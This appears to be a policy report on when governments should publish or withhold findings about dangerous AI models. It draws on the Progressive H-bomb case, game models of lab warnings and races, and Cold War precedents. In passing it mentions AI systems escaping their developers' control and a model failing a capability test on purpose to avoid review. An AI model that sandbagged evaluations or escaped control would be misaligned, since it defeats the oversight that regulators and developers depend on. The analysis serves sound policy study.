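Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that government statements in the lawsuit against *The Progressive* had in effect confirmed that Morland's design was largely right, which nobody could have established from public sources alone. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers published it, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union also found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Officials there had declassified it by mistake.

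Meanwhile Charles Hansen, a Californian computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own H-bomb design in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September. The Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported that the Justice Department gave up its case the next day. By then the case had cost the magazine $150,000. The magazine published Morland's article in November.

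The government delayed the article by about six months and made it far more famous. Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a bomb. The delay might still have been worthwhile if the information had stayed secret, but an amateur had worked out a similar design without seeing the article.

### Legal limits on stopping publication

A court order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, and American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment. In 1931 the Supreme Court suggested that the government could still stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, and the Court ruled against it six to three. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication must surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" before a court may prevent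 it.

Warren concluded that Morland's article met that standard. He relied heavily on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons even if a private person produced it. The government dropped the case before an appeals court could decide whether he was right, so his ruling is a weak precedent.

No comparable statute covers AI research. Mark and Scher think a court would demand hard evidence before blocking a publication about AI, and that speculative risks might not be enough. In September 2025, they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power. Tests of Mythos have since given officials much stronger evidence about AI's ability to hack. A working exploit for unpatched hospital software might now meet Stewart's standard, because someone could use it within hours, but a general statement that a model can find flaws in such software almost certainly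 would not.

The government may have more power over a model than over an article about it. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect research papers and the algorithms people write for training models. They doubt that courts would protect model weights, because people do not use them to communicate ideas. A licensing system for releasing models might also survive a challenge if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court.

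Officials can ask people not to publish, but those people may refuse. In 2005 the US health department asked a scientific journal to withhold a study of how someone could poison the milk supply. Holtcamp recounts that the journal published it, arguing that the public should know about the danger. American courts also have little power over foreign publishers. A government can classify its own evidence and punish employees who reveal it, but it can't keep a finding secret once an outsider makes the same discovery and publishes it.

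### When withholding a detail helps

Before keeping a detail secret, officials should ask whether it is already known, whether rivals or criminals would find it soon, and whether defenders can act without it.

"Already known" is a matter of degree. Facts scattered across twenty technical papers are public, but collecting them in a clear explanation can still help an attacker. Once a fact has been in the newspapers for a week, official silence hides almost nothing from attackers and leaves defenders unsure whether the reports are true.

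The benefit of telling only defenders about a flaw depends on how long attackers would take to find it themselves. Suppose attackers would need *a* months to find it, and defenders need *r* months to repair it once they know. If officials publish everything, attackers can use the flaw for *r* months. If officials tell only the defenders, attackers can use it for *r* − *a* months, or not at all if *a* is larger than *r*. If officials tell nobody, defenders learn of the flaw from the first attack, and attackers again have *r* months.

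If repairs take three months (*r*) and attacks would begin in six (*a*), a private warning prevents the attacks completely. If *a* is only one month, the warning shortens the dangerous period from three months to two. That gain shrinks if the warning doesn't reach everyone. If half the organisations at risk hear nothing until the attacks begin, they are exposed for three months, and the average across all organisations rises to two and a half. A fully public account would then be better if it persuaded everyone to finish the repair in two months.

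Officials can often do better still by announcing the danger and sending the details only to the people who will write the repair. The announcement might help attackers find the flaw in four months instead of six, but the repair would be finished in three.

When no repair exists, secrecy can only gain time. Warren thought this could be reason enough for it, writing that "time itself may be very important" and noting that Hitler's V-weapons came too late to change the outcome of the Second World War. But the extra time helps only if people know to use it. If officials hide a biological danger for six months and tell no hospitals, vaccine makers or DNA suppliers, they may only postpone the harm.

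Whether defenders need a particular detail depends on their task. Most NSABB members thought that knowing the mutations would help people watching for dangerous flu strains. Warren saw no reason citizens needed the technical details of a hydrogen bomb to debate nuclear policy.

### Hiding the evidence and hiding the emergency

The H5N1 and hydrogen bomb disputes are not good precedents for keeping an entire emergency secret, because they were about technical evidence and nobody was trying to hide that the danger existed. The Energy Department wanted to remove certain passages from Morland's article. The NSABB wanted to announce that H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, which it considered an important warning. At first, it wanted to withhold only what would help someone make the virus.

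The US government drew a similar line after it dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Six days later it released an official history of the project that the physicist Henry Smyth had written in advance. The government's rules allowed officials to release information that was already widely known or had no significance for making bombs. They had kept the whole project secret during the war, when learning of it would have shown Germany that the Americans thought a bomb was achievable.

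Announcing an AI emergency could give away dangerous information if it revealed a possibility that hardly anyone had considered. This is unlikely for hacking or biological weapons, because developers openly test whether their models can help with either. Criminals would learn little from hearing that a model had passed such a test. Rival developers and governments would learn more, because they would find out how far another developer had got.

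## Whether an announcement makes rivals race

A rival company or government that hears a warning about a dangerous AI model has a reason to be careful about building a similar one. It also has a reason to hurry, because it now knows that somebody has managed to build such a model. Withholding the technical details does not remove the reason to hurry, because a rival can learn of both the model's existence and its danger without them.

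Companies react to news of each other's progress. OpenAI has said it began a concentrated attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. It is harder to show that a safety warning has had the same effect. A week after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, OpenAI expanded its own programme for giving security specialists access to its models. But the programme had existed since February, and as Ding points out, public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing", so he seems to have taken it partly as a boast.

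### A model of warnings between companies

Ding treats the problem as a game between two AI laboratories. One laboratory, the sender, tests its own model and sometimes finds hard evidence of a hazard, which it can publish as a warning or keep to itself. If it publishes, defenders can act and everyone knows the hazard is real, but nobody learns directly how advanced the sender's research is. The rival then either keeps to its research schedule or speeds up. The values in the table are illustrative.

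| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that a lab is advanced, given that it has found a hazard | 0.6 |
| v_H, v_L | What the rival gains by speeding up if the sender is advanced, and if it is not | 10, 0 |
| c | The rival's ordinary cost of speeding up | 3 |
| h | The rival's extra expected loss from speeding up when the hazard is real | 1 |
| b | What the sender gains from warning, including any outside reward | 1.5 |
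| C | The highest possible cost of preparing a warning; the actual cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C | 10 |
| K_H, K_L | What the sender loses if the rival speeds up, when the sender is advanced and when it is not | 3, 1 |
| x | Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | about 0.33 |

Speeding up is worth more to the rival if the sender is advanced, because the sender may be about to win a market that the rival could still contest. After a warning, speeding up pays only if the rival thinks the chance that the sender is advanced is at least

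u = (c + h − v_L) ÷ (v_H − v_L)

which is 0.4 here. If there were no hazard, h would drop out and the threshold would be 0.3, so the news of danger does make the rival a little more cautious. The news of progress is stronger in this example. If one test in five finds a hazard, and 10% of labs without a hazard are advanced, the rival starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the sender is advanced. Learning that a randomly chosen lab had found a hazard would raise that to q, or 60%.

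If q were no higher than u, the rival would never speed up after a warning. Here q is higher, but the rival still speeds up only some of the time, because senders choose whether to warn. If it always sped up, an advanced sender would lose 3 by warning and gain at most 1.5, so it would stay silent. Every warning would then come from a lab that was not advanced, and the rival would have no reason to speed up. If the rival never sped up, advanced labs would warn as often as the others, 60% of warnings would come from them, and the rival would benefit from speeding up.

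The stable outcome lies in between. The rival speeds up with probability

x = min(1, b ÷ b†), where b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L) ÷ (q − u)

b† is the gain from warning at which the rival would speed up every time. Here it is 3 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 2 ÷ 0.2), or 4.6, so x is 1.5 ÷ 4.6, about 0.33. Advanced labs have more to lose, so they warn less often than other labs. The rival knows this, so after a warning it puts the chance that the sender is advanced at 40% instead of 60%. At exactly 40%, the rival does equally well whether or not it speeds up.

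### Rewards, accidents and private reports

A government that wants more warnings might pay for them or offer companies legal protection. If that doubles b from 1.5 to 3, labs issue twice as many warnings, but the rival also becomes twice as likely to speed up after each one, so rushed responses quadruple. The rival's belief stays at 40% because the extra rushing deters just enough advanced labs to keep it there. An official who counted the warnings and checked how advanced the senders were would see twice as many warnings from the same mix of senders, and could easily miss the change in the rival's behaviour. If rivals have different thresholds, the belief rises somewhat instead of staying constant.

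More warnings can also lead to more accidents. In Ding's numerical example, defenders who act on a warning cut the chance of an accident by three percentage points, while a rival that speeds up raises it by four. A warning therefore increases the risk only if the rival speeds up more than 75% of the time, which happens when b exceeds 3.45 with the values used here.

Ding proves that a lab with no outside reward for warning will warn only if it expects the warning to prevent more harm than the rival's response will cause, because the lab would suffer from an accident too. Payments and publicity weaken this safeguard, as does any harm to people whose losses the lab does not share. Most of the harm from an AI accident would probably fall on such people.

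Ding then adds a confidential channel that lets a lab warn defenders without its rival knowing. Suppose a private report reaches fewer defenders, so it cuts accident risk by two points instead of three and is worth 1.25 to the lab instead of 1.5. Advanced labs then divide their reports between the two channels, while other labs still warn publicly. The table compares the results.

| | b = 1.5 | b = 3 | b = 1.5, with a private channel |
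|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that report a hazard they have found | 5.2% | 10.4% | 12.5%, half of them privately |
| Other labs that report one | 11.7% | 23.5% | 14.2% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 33% | 65% | 8% |
| Rival's belief, after a public warning, that the sender is advanced | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Change in the chance of an accident once a lab has found a hazard (percentage points) | −0.13 | −0.06 | −0.33 |

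The private channel also makes public warnings safer, because if a rival rushed after every public warning, the advanced labs would report privately instead, and the rival would again have no warnings to react to. But this result depends on the private reports staying private. News of the April bank meeting leaked in two days, so the model supports confidential reports to a coordinator or a few software maintainers much better than it supports a secret warning to a whole industry.

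### When a government gives the warning

Ding's model concerns companies, and some of its conclusions change when a government makes the announcement. A company can protect its lead by staying silent, which is why the rival discounts the warnings it hears. Officials remove that option if they announce the finding themselves. If the government published every hazard its testers found, the rival would put the chance that the developer was advanced at the full 60%, and would speed up every time. Ding reaches the same conclusion about compulsory reports. A government that chose its announcements case by case would probably keep quiet about its country's most valuable leads, and foreign rivals would learn to discount the announcements it did make.

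Rivals in the model can also verify warnings, whereas a government that announces a classified finding asks them to take its word. Officials in Beijing might believe that an American lab had made an advance but suspect Washington of exaggerating the danger to slow China down. The announcement would then give them a reason to hurry without making them more careful. Publishing some evidence of the danger could therefore make a race less likely, as long as the evidence did not also show how to build the AI system.

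A government has an advantage over a company because it may be able to restrain its country's developers. A rival that hears of a dangerous model has less to fear from waiting if it can see that the developer has delayed the model.

States, unlike companies, can also respond with military force. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which of them is ahead. A government that feared a rival's AI could find its submarines or otherwise neutralize its nuclear deterrent might be quick to use force in a crisis, even if the fear was mistaken. Announcing such a breakthrough could therefore provoke an attack rather than just faster research. Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence,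 meaning AI far beyond human ability. If they are right, a careless American announcement could help draw China into a race.

### What rivals know about each other

In Ding's account, the rival speeds up because it thinks it can still catch the sender. If the lead were too large to close, the same news would discourage it. Researchers had already studied whether information about a competitor makes a race more dangerous, and the best-known model has mixed results.

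Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project succeeds with a probability of 70% and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, e, runs from 0, if they do not mind who wins, to 1, if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

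| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong enmity, skill matters more (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Milder enmity, skill matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, it is always safest if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. No government could bring that about, because developers constantly test their own systems, so the practical question is whether they should also know each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, whereas when both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the other team is close behind. Making capabilities public therefore increases the danger in the example with strong enmity and reduces it in the example with milder enmity.

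The most capable team always wins in that model, which is unrealistic, since research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck through a number called decisiveness, m. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the chance that state 1 wins is

e^(m·k₁) ÷ (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, and 98% of the time if m is 20. When m is low, cutting corners gains a state little, so both states stay careful. Public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge, because some states learn that they are far behind and stop competing so hard. When m is high, states that learn they are close have a strong reason to skimp on safety. In the paper's main example, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the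 two once m passes about 6.

Nobody has measured m for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is difficult to quantify. They expect it to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Most frontier models fit that description, and leading developers tend to be only months apart. This suggests that revealing each developer's progress would be riskier in AI than in a field where success is mostly luck, though this is an informed guess.

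How hostile the rivals are to each other also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that if competitors are only moderately hostile, the one behind will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same research also found that a larger gap makes the race safer when enmity is low and more dangerous when it is high. News that an American lab was far ahead might therefore reassure the British government but alarm the Chinese government.

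Emery-Xu and colleagues' Cold War examples also show that proof matters. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out long-range missiles "like sausages". He hoped the Americans would conclude that they could not catch up, but they could not check the claim, so they assumed the worst and built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 was a real demonstration, and the United States, which was close behind, launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s without starting a race.

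The paper uses these cases to illustrate its theory, so they are not an independent test of it. Still, Khrushchev's boast is a warning to anyone drafting a short announcement about a very powerful AI system. Foreign officials who cannot tell how powerful the system is may prepare for something much worse than what exists.

### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in such a race. They paired participants recruited online and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately: 2.4 units rather than 1 against a safe opponent, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one.

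The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

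The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and people's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the clearest was that players copied each other. When a player had chosen safely and the race was roughly level, the player's odds of choosing unsafely in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafely.

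The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest statistical model, each step a player fell behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but only after a round in which both players chose safely. Of the four models that included race position, this was the only one in which its effect was statistically significant at the 5% level. In two simpler models, players who were ahead appeared slightly more likely to choose unsafe development, but the difference was not significant.

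The players could always see each other's progress, so the experiment cannot show what happens when one side suddenly learns that the other is ahead. They also played for a few pounds and risked only their own winnings, whereas a careless AI developer puts other people at risk. But if officials and executives copy each other even somewhat as the players did, a rival will care whether the developer that found a danger slowed down afterwards, and a government can include that information in its announcement.

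### The Soviet atomic test of 1949

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet atomic test, which Moscow had carried out on 29 August without announcing it. Within about two weeks, a panel of scientists led by Vannevar Bush confirmed that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion.

President Truman then had to decide whether to tell the public. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, urged him on 20 September to do so at once. Many people already knew, so the news would probably leak, and Lilienthal thought Americans should hear it from a president who was clearly in control. Truman hesitated because he was not convinced that the Soviet Union had a bomb, and he worried about alarming people in the week Britain devalued the pound. An announcement would also show Moscow that the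 United States could detect its tests.

Truman's short announcement on 23 September referred to "an atomic explosion" instead of a bomb, and did not explain how the government knew. Two days later the Soviet news agency suggested that the Americans might have noticed construction blasting, and added that the Soviet Union had known the secret of the bomb since 1947.

The United States then sped up its nuclear weapons work. By early October Lewis Strauss, one of Lilienthal's fellow commissioners, was calling for an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Truman approved a large increase in the production of nuclear material that month, and on 31 January 1950 he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. The American stockpile grew from about 170 weapons in 1949 to more than 1,100 in 1953, though much of that growth was due to the Korean War.

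The arms race sped up mainly because of the Soviet test itself rather than Truman's announcement of it. Strauss and other supporters of the hydrogen bomb had learned of the test through secret channels, and would surely have made the same case if Truman had said nothing. Publicity did add pressure from Congress and the newspapers.

Truman had announced a rival's advance, so Americans were the ones who felt they were falling behind. If a government announced that a foreign laboratory had built a dangerous AI system, domestic developers and legislators would likewise demand a faster programme, and officials who wanted a careful response would have to argue for one that same day.

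Truman's statement about the hydrogen bomb in January 1950 is a better test of Ding's idea, because this time he was announcing an American effort. Less than four weeks later, the Soviet Council of Ministers ordered an intensified programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists had been studying the idea for several years, so Truman did not start their work, but the timing suggests he made it more urgent. Silence might have gained him little in the long run. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

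### What Georgy Flyorov learned from silence

A rival can also learn from silence if it expected to hear something. American physicists began to conceal their results on nuclear fission around 1940, as a bomb became a more realistic prospect. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to a discovery he had helped make about uranium. He found no response. American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and the leading researchers seemed to have stopped publishing on the subject.

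Flyorov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb. He wrote to several officials and, that April, to Stalin, arguing that the silence was the best evidence of intensive work abroad. The Soviet government ordered physicists to resume uranium research in September 1942. His letter may not have been decisive, because Soviet spies had already obtained detailed reports on British plans for a bomb. But Flyorov had reached the right conclusion from his reading in a library, without access to those reports.

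Silence is much less informative in Ding's model. With the numbers used earlier, a rival that hears no warning lowers its estimate that the sender is advanced from 20% to 19.7%. Most labs have found no hazard, and most of those that have found one say nothing, so the rival would expect silence in any case. Flyorov, by contrast, had expected a steady flow of papers, so he could infer a great deal from their absence.

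AI developers and governments have created many similar expectations. Companies publish test scores when they release a model, customers wait for the next version, and until June 2026 the government's testers at CAISI published some of their assessments. A foreign analyst would notice if one laboratory's results stopped appearing. When officials told CAISI to stop publishing altogether, they revealed less than they would have by skipping a single report, because the order covered every model. A government that wants to be able to stay silent without drawing notice therefore needs to stay silent on ordinary days too, which considerably harms everyone who uses the information.

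### Private warnings between governments

A government can also warn a rival government privately. After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the two countries announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House called AI "super intelligence". Negotiators had discussed AI before the summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The leaders also agreed to work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

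The confidential channel in Ding's model works because the rival never learns of the report, but through the new channel the rival hears about the danger directly. It may also infer that the other side has advanced, just as it would from a public statement. A private message does avoid some of the domestic pressure that followed Truman's announcement, and officials can explain what they are doing about the danger and answer questions.

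Such a channel therefore suits a loss of control better than a dangerous advance that the developer still controls. If a system escaped, American officials might need Chinese help to find it, and they would mostly be reporting a failure. The escape might suggest that the developer is advanced, but Beijing would have an obvious reason to deal with the system before trying to catch up. If an American company had instead built a model with unprecedented hacking ability and still controlled it, a private warning would reveal the advance to the government most likely to respond by racing. Officials would probably give that warning only if they thought the news was about to come out anyway.

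Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the U.S. and China should each be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. By mid-November the two governments had published very little about how the channel for these alerts would work. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, public statements did not explain who would staff it, which incidents would count or what the recipient should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. It also cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

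In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and of unidentified objects on their missile warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar agreement for AI could start by covering systems operating outside their developer's control on the other country's networks, and the theft of dangerous models by criminals or terrorists. Neither government would have to disclose a new capability that it still controlled.

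Even a clear agreement fails if nobody answers or passes on the message. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. In 1995 Norway told Russia that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The crews thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine, and officers brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike before working out that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

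The recipient also has to believe the warning. In March 2024 American officials told Russia, in public and in private, that extremists might attack a large gathering in Moscow. President Putin dismissed the public warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside the city. An AI warning would be easier to dismiss, because the recipient could suspect a ploy to slow its own AI development. Evidence the recipient could check itself, such as the signature of an escaped system on its own networks, would help more than assurances.

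## Publishing part of a finding

Governments already publish parts of sensitive findings in other fields. American export rules state how powerful a chip can be before its seller needs a licence, while officials keep some of their assessment methods secret. The Federal Reserve tells a few legislators about emergency loans within a week, and the public learns the borrowers' names a year or more later. Officials could adapt these and other arrangements to an AI emergency, but each has weaknesses that past cases make fairly clear.

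### A public threshold with classified tests

A public threshold lets a company know in advance whether the government will want to examine its product. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) points out that export rules have set public thresholds for decades, using key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computer hardware. De Mooy proposes that the government also publish the capability or amount of computing that triggers a review of a frontier model and keep only the tests classified, whereas under Executive Order 14409 both are classified.

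Publishing only part of a finding lets the government keep the test tasks secret, since they would show an enemy what worries officials most. It also lets outsiders check whether the government reviews every company that crosses the threshold.

The usual objection to publishing a threshold is that companies will design products to stay just below it, and they have. In the 1990s American companies needed a licence to export strong encryption, so Netscape gave foreign users a browser with short, 40-bit keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke one of these keys in eight days. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. A month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the processing power of a restricted chip but slower connections, and officials took a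 year to tighten the rule.

For AI, the published number is usually a threshold for the computing used in training. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets it at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵. De Mooy notes that a developer can keep a training run just under such a threshold, that better algorithms achieve more with the same computing, and that cheap additional training can give a finished model new abilities. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today is over the House bill's threshold, but in a year a competitor could build its equal without exceeding it. The bill counts later training towards the total, which helps a little. But it lets officials raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so they could not adjust it for better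 algorithms.

If a threshold measures hacking ability directly, a developer that weakens its model's hacking skills to avoid a review has made the model safer. Evasion is a much stronger objection when the threshold uses a stand-in such as computing power, or a test that a model could fail on purpose. De Mooy would therefore use the published number only to decide who gets a review, and base the result on tests of dangerous abilities. Officials would still need a way to examine a model that falls below the threshold but looks dangerous.

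### A public finding with a classified annex

Officials can also write a public document and a classified annex. The public document announces the emergency, its general grounds and the measures taken. The annex contains the evidence, such as intelligence sources or working attack methods, for legislators and judges to read. This works only if the public document accurately reflects the annex and someone reads both.

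Neither condition held before the Iraq war. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies gave Congress a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and published a shorter version a few days later. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version had dropped phrases such as "we judge", which made opinions look like facts. *The Washington Post* reported that no more than six senators had read the classified estimate beyond its five-page summary.

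The same thing could easily happen to an AI finding. Testers might write that a model "succeeded in three of ten attempts against an undefended network", and the announcement might say the model can take over company networks. A rule could require the public document to state how confident the agencies are and whether any of them disagreed, since neither fact would help an attacker.

### Telling legislators now and the public later

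Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has had to report its emergency lending to two congressional committees within seven days. Its chair can ask that the borrowers' names go only to the committees' leaders. A year after it closes the lending programme, the Fed must publish the names, amounts and terms. The delay gives banks time to recover before depositors learn that they needed help, and officials know from the start that outsiders will check their decisions.

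Since 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had four business days to disclose a cyberattack once they decide that it matters to investors. If the attorney general finds that disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety, the company can wait 30 days, then another 30, and in extraordinary cases 60 more. AT&T used two such delays in 2024 before disclosing the theft of call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. Officials have to justify each extension, whereas an ordinary classified finding stays secret for years unless somebody acts to release it.

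Publication is automatic only if officials cannot keep postponing it. In 1992 Congress ordered the release of all records on President Kennedy's assassination by October 2017, unless the president certified that disclosure would cause harm. Presidents Trump and Biden both postponed some releases, and thousands of documents remained partly secret until 2025. A stricter law for AI findings could allow one or two short extensions and let a court decide on any further delay.

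Publishing a finding later improves accountability but does not help with defence, because a hospital cannot use a warning that arrives a year after an attack. Delayed publication therefore suits emergencies in which people outside government have little to do.

### Graded public alerts

With an alert system, a government publishes the urgency of a threat but not the evidence for it. The best-known American example began in March 2002, when the government introduced a five-colour scale for the risk of terrorism. For nine years the level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. Officials sometimes raised it to orange without explaining the threat, so people learned that they should worry but not what to do. In March 2003 the US Conference of Mayors estimated that cities were spending an extra $70 million a week on security because of the Iraq war and the orange alert. Tom Ridge, the first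 homeland security secretary, later wrote that cabinet colleagues had urged him to raise the level just before the 2004 election, and that he had wondered whether their reasons were political.

In 2011 the government replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which has an "elevated" alert for a credible threat and an "imminent" alert for one that is also specific and about to happen. Each alert must include as much detail about the threat as officials can safely give, advice on what people should do, and an expiry date. This is a much better design, but the Department of Homeland Security issued neither kind of alert in the system's first ten years. In 2015 it added a "bulletin" for general trends, and it has relied on bulletins since.

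Grades for AI would be more useful if each one triggered a specific response, such as a shorter deadline for banks to install fixes. The grades could be based on a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in 2025. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes it, a model that approaches a "yellow line" needs more protection and oversight before work continues, and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on development or release. Developers are meant to apply these lines to their own models, but officials could announce which line a model had crossed without publishing the test.

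### Defenders first, on a fixed timetable

Staged disclosure means telling different audiences different amounts at different times, following a fixed plan. In the software case, the companies that write the repairs would learn of the flaws immediately. Banks, hospitals and utilities would then hear which systems to watch and when to expect repairs. The public would hear the general grounds at the same time or soon after, and technical details would follow once most organisations had installed the repairs. Anthropic's Project Glasswing resembled this plan, but the company chose the recipients itself.

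A public body could run the plan instead. Executive Order 14409 called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by early July 2026 to collect information on flaws and threats related to AI. The Congressional Research Service thinks the clearinghouse could strengthen defences if its information is timely and useful, but warns that a federal collection of sensitive details about models and threats would attract attackers.

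Recipients can also misuse an early warning. Since 2008 Microsoft has told selected security companies about flaws shortly before it releases the repairs. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. In July 2025 hackers began exploiting flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software the day before a scheduled repair, and Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked them. It later stopped giving some Chinese members working code for exploiting flaws. A government plan therefore needs a rule for abandoning its disclosure timetable. If attacks begin or the news leaks, officials should warn everyone immediately, using an announcement written in advance.

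### De Mooy's five questions

The White House withheld its August 2026 framework for testing frontier models. De Mooy responded with five questions about it that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer.

| Question | What De Mooy would publish | What was public in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model subject to review? | The kinds of capability, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director decides | That hacking ability counts |
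| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | A maximum period, after which the developer may release the model | "Up to thirty days", with no rule on extensions |
| Who gets early access? | The criteria for choosing organisations | That roughly 100 organisations had it |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | A right to written reasons, a way out of the restriction and an appeal to another authority | No procedure |
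| What will the public hear, and when? | Yearly statistics, summaries for Congress and prompt notice of any restriction | No commitment to report anything |

The second standard is the most demanding. To keep a model off the market after the deadline, officials would have to invoke a legal power and state their grounds. But no existing statute clearly lets the government stop an American company from releasing a model to Americans. If testers found a serious danger on day 29, officials might have only a request to the developer and the export rules to work with. Release by default is therefore sensible only if Congress also creates an emergency power for the rare case when release would be disastrous.

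De Mooy would let officials classify technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. Under that rule, the public would have learned of the limits on GPT-5.6 even if OpenAI had said nothing. But when officials disclose a restriction on an unreleased model, rivals also learn that the model is powerful. Yearly statistics reveal much less, but officials can choose unhelpful ones. For example, the US government decides whether to report software flaws it discovers or keep them for its own use. For 2023, it published the number it had reported, 39, but not the number it had kept.

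De Mooy also wants consequences for agencies that fail to report. They would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures would end the arrangement unless Congress renewed it. She adds that reviews of single models will miss dangers that arise when many AI agents work together and share tools. A published threshold for one model would not cover those dangers.

### What incident-reporting laws reveal

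Several governments already require developers to report AI incidents. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives them 72 hours. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since passed its own law. The EU's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign it must show in another way that they meet the AI Act's binding duties.

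The laws require developers to publish their general safety plans, but incident reports go to officials. California exempts these reports from its public records law and, starting in 2027, will publish only anonymised yearly totals. Residents can therefore read a company's plan for preventing a loss of control but may not find out if one has happened there.

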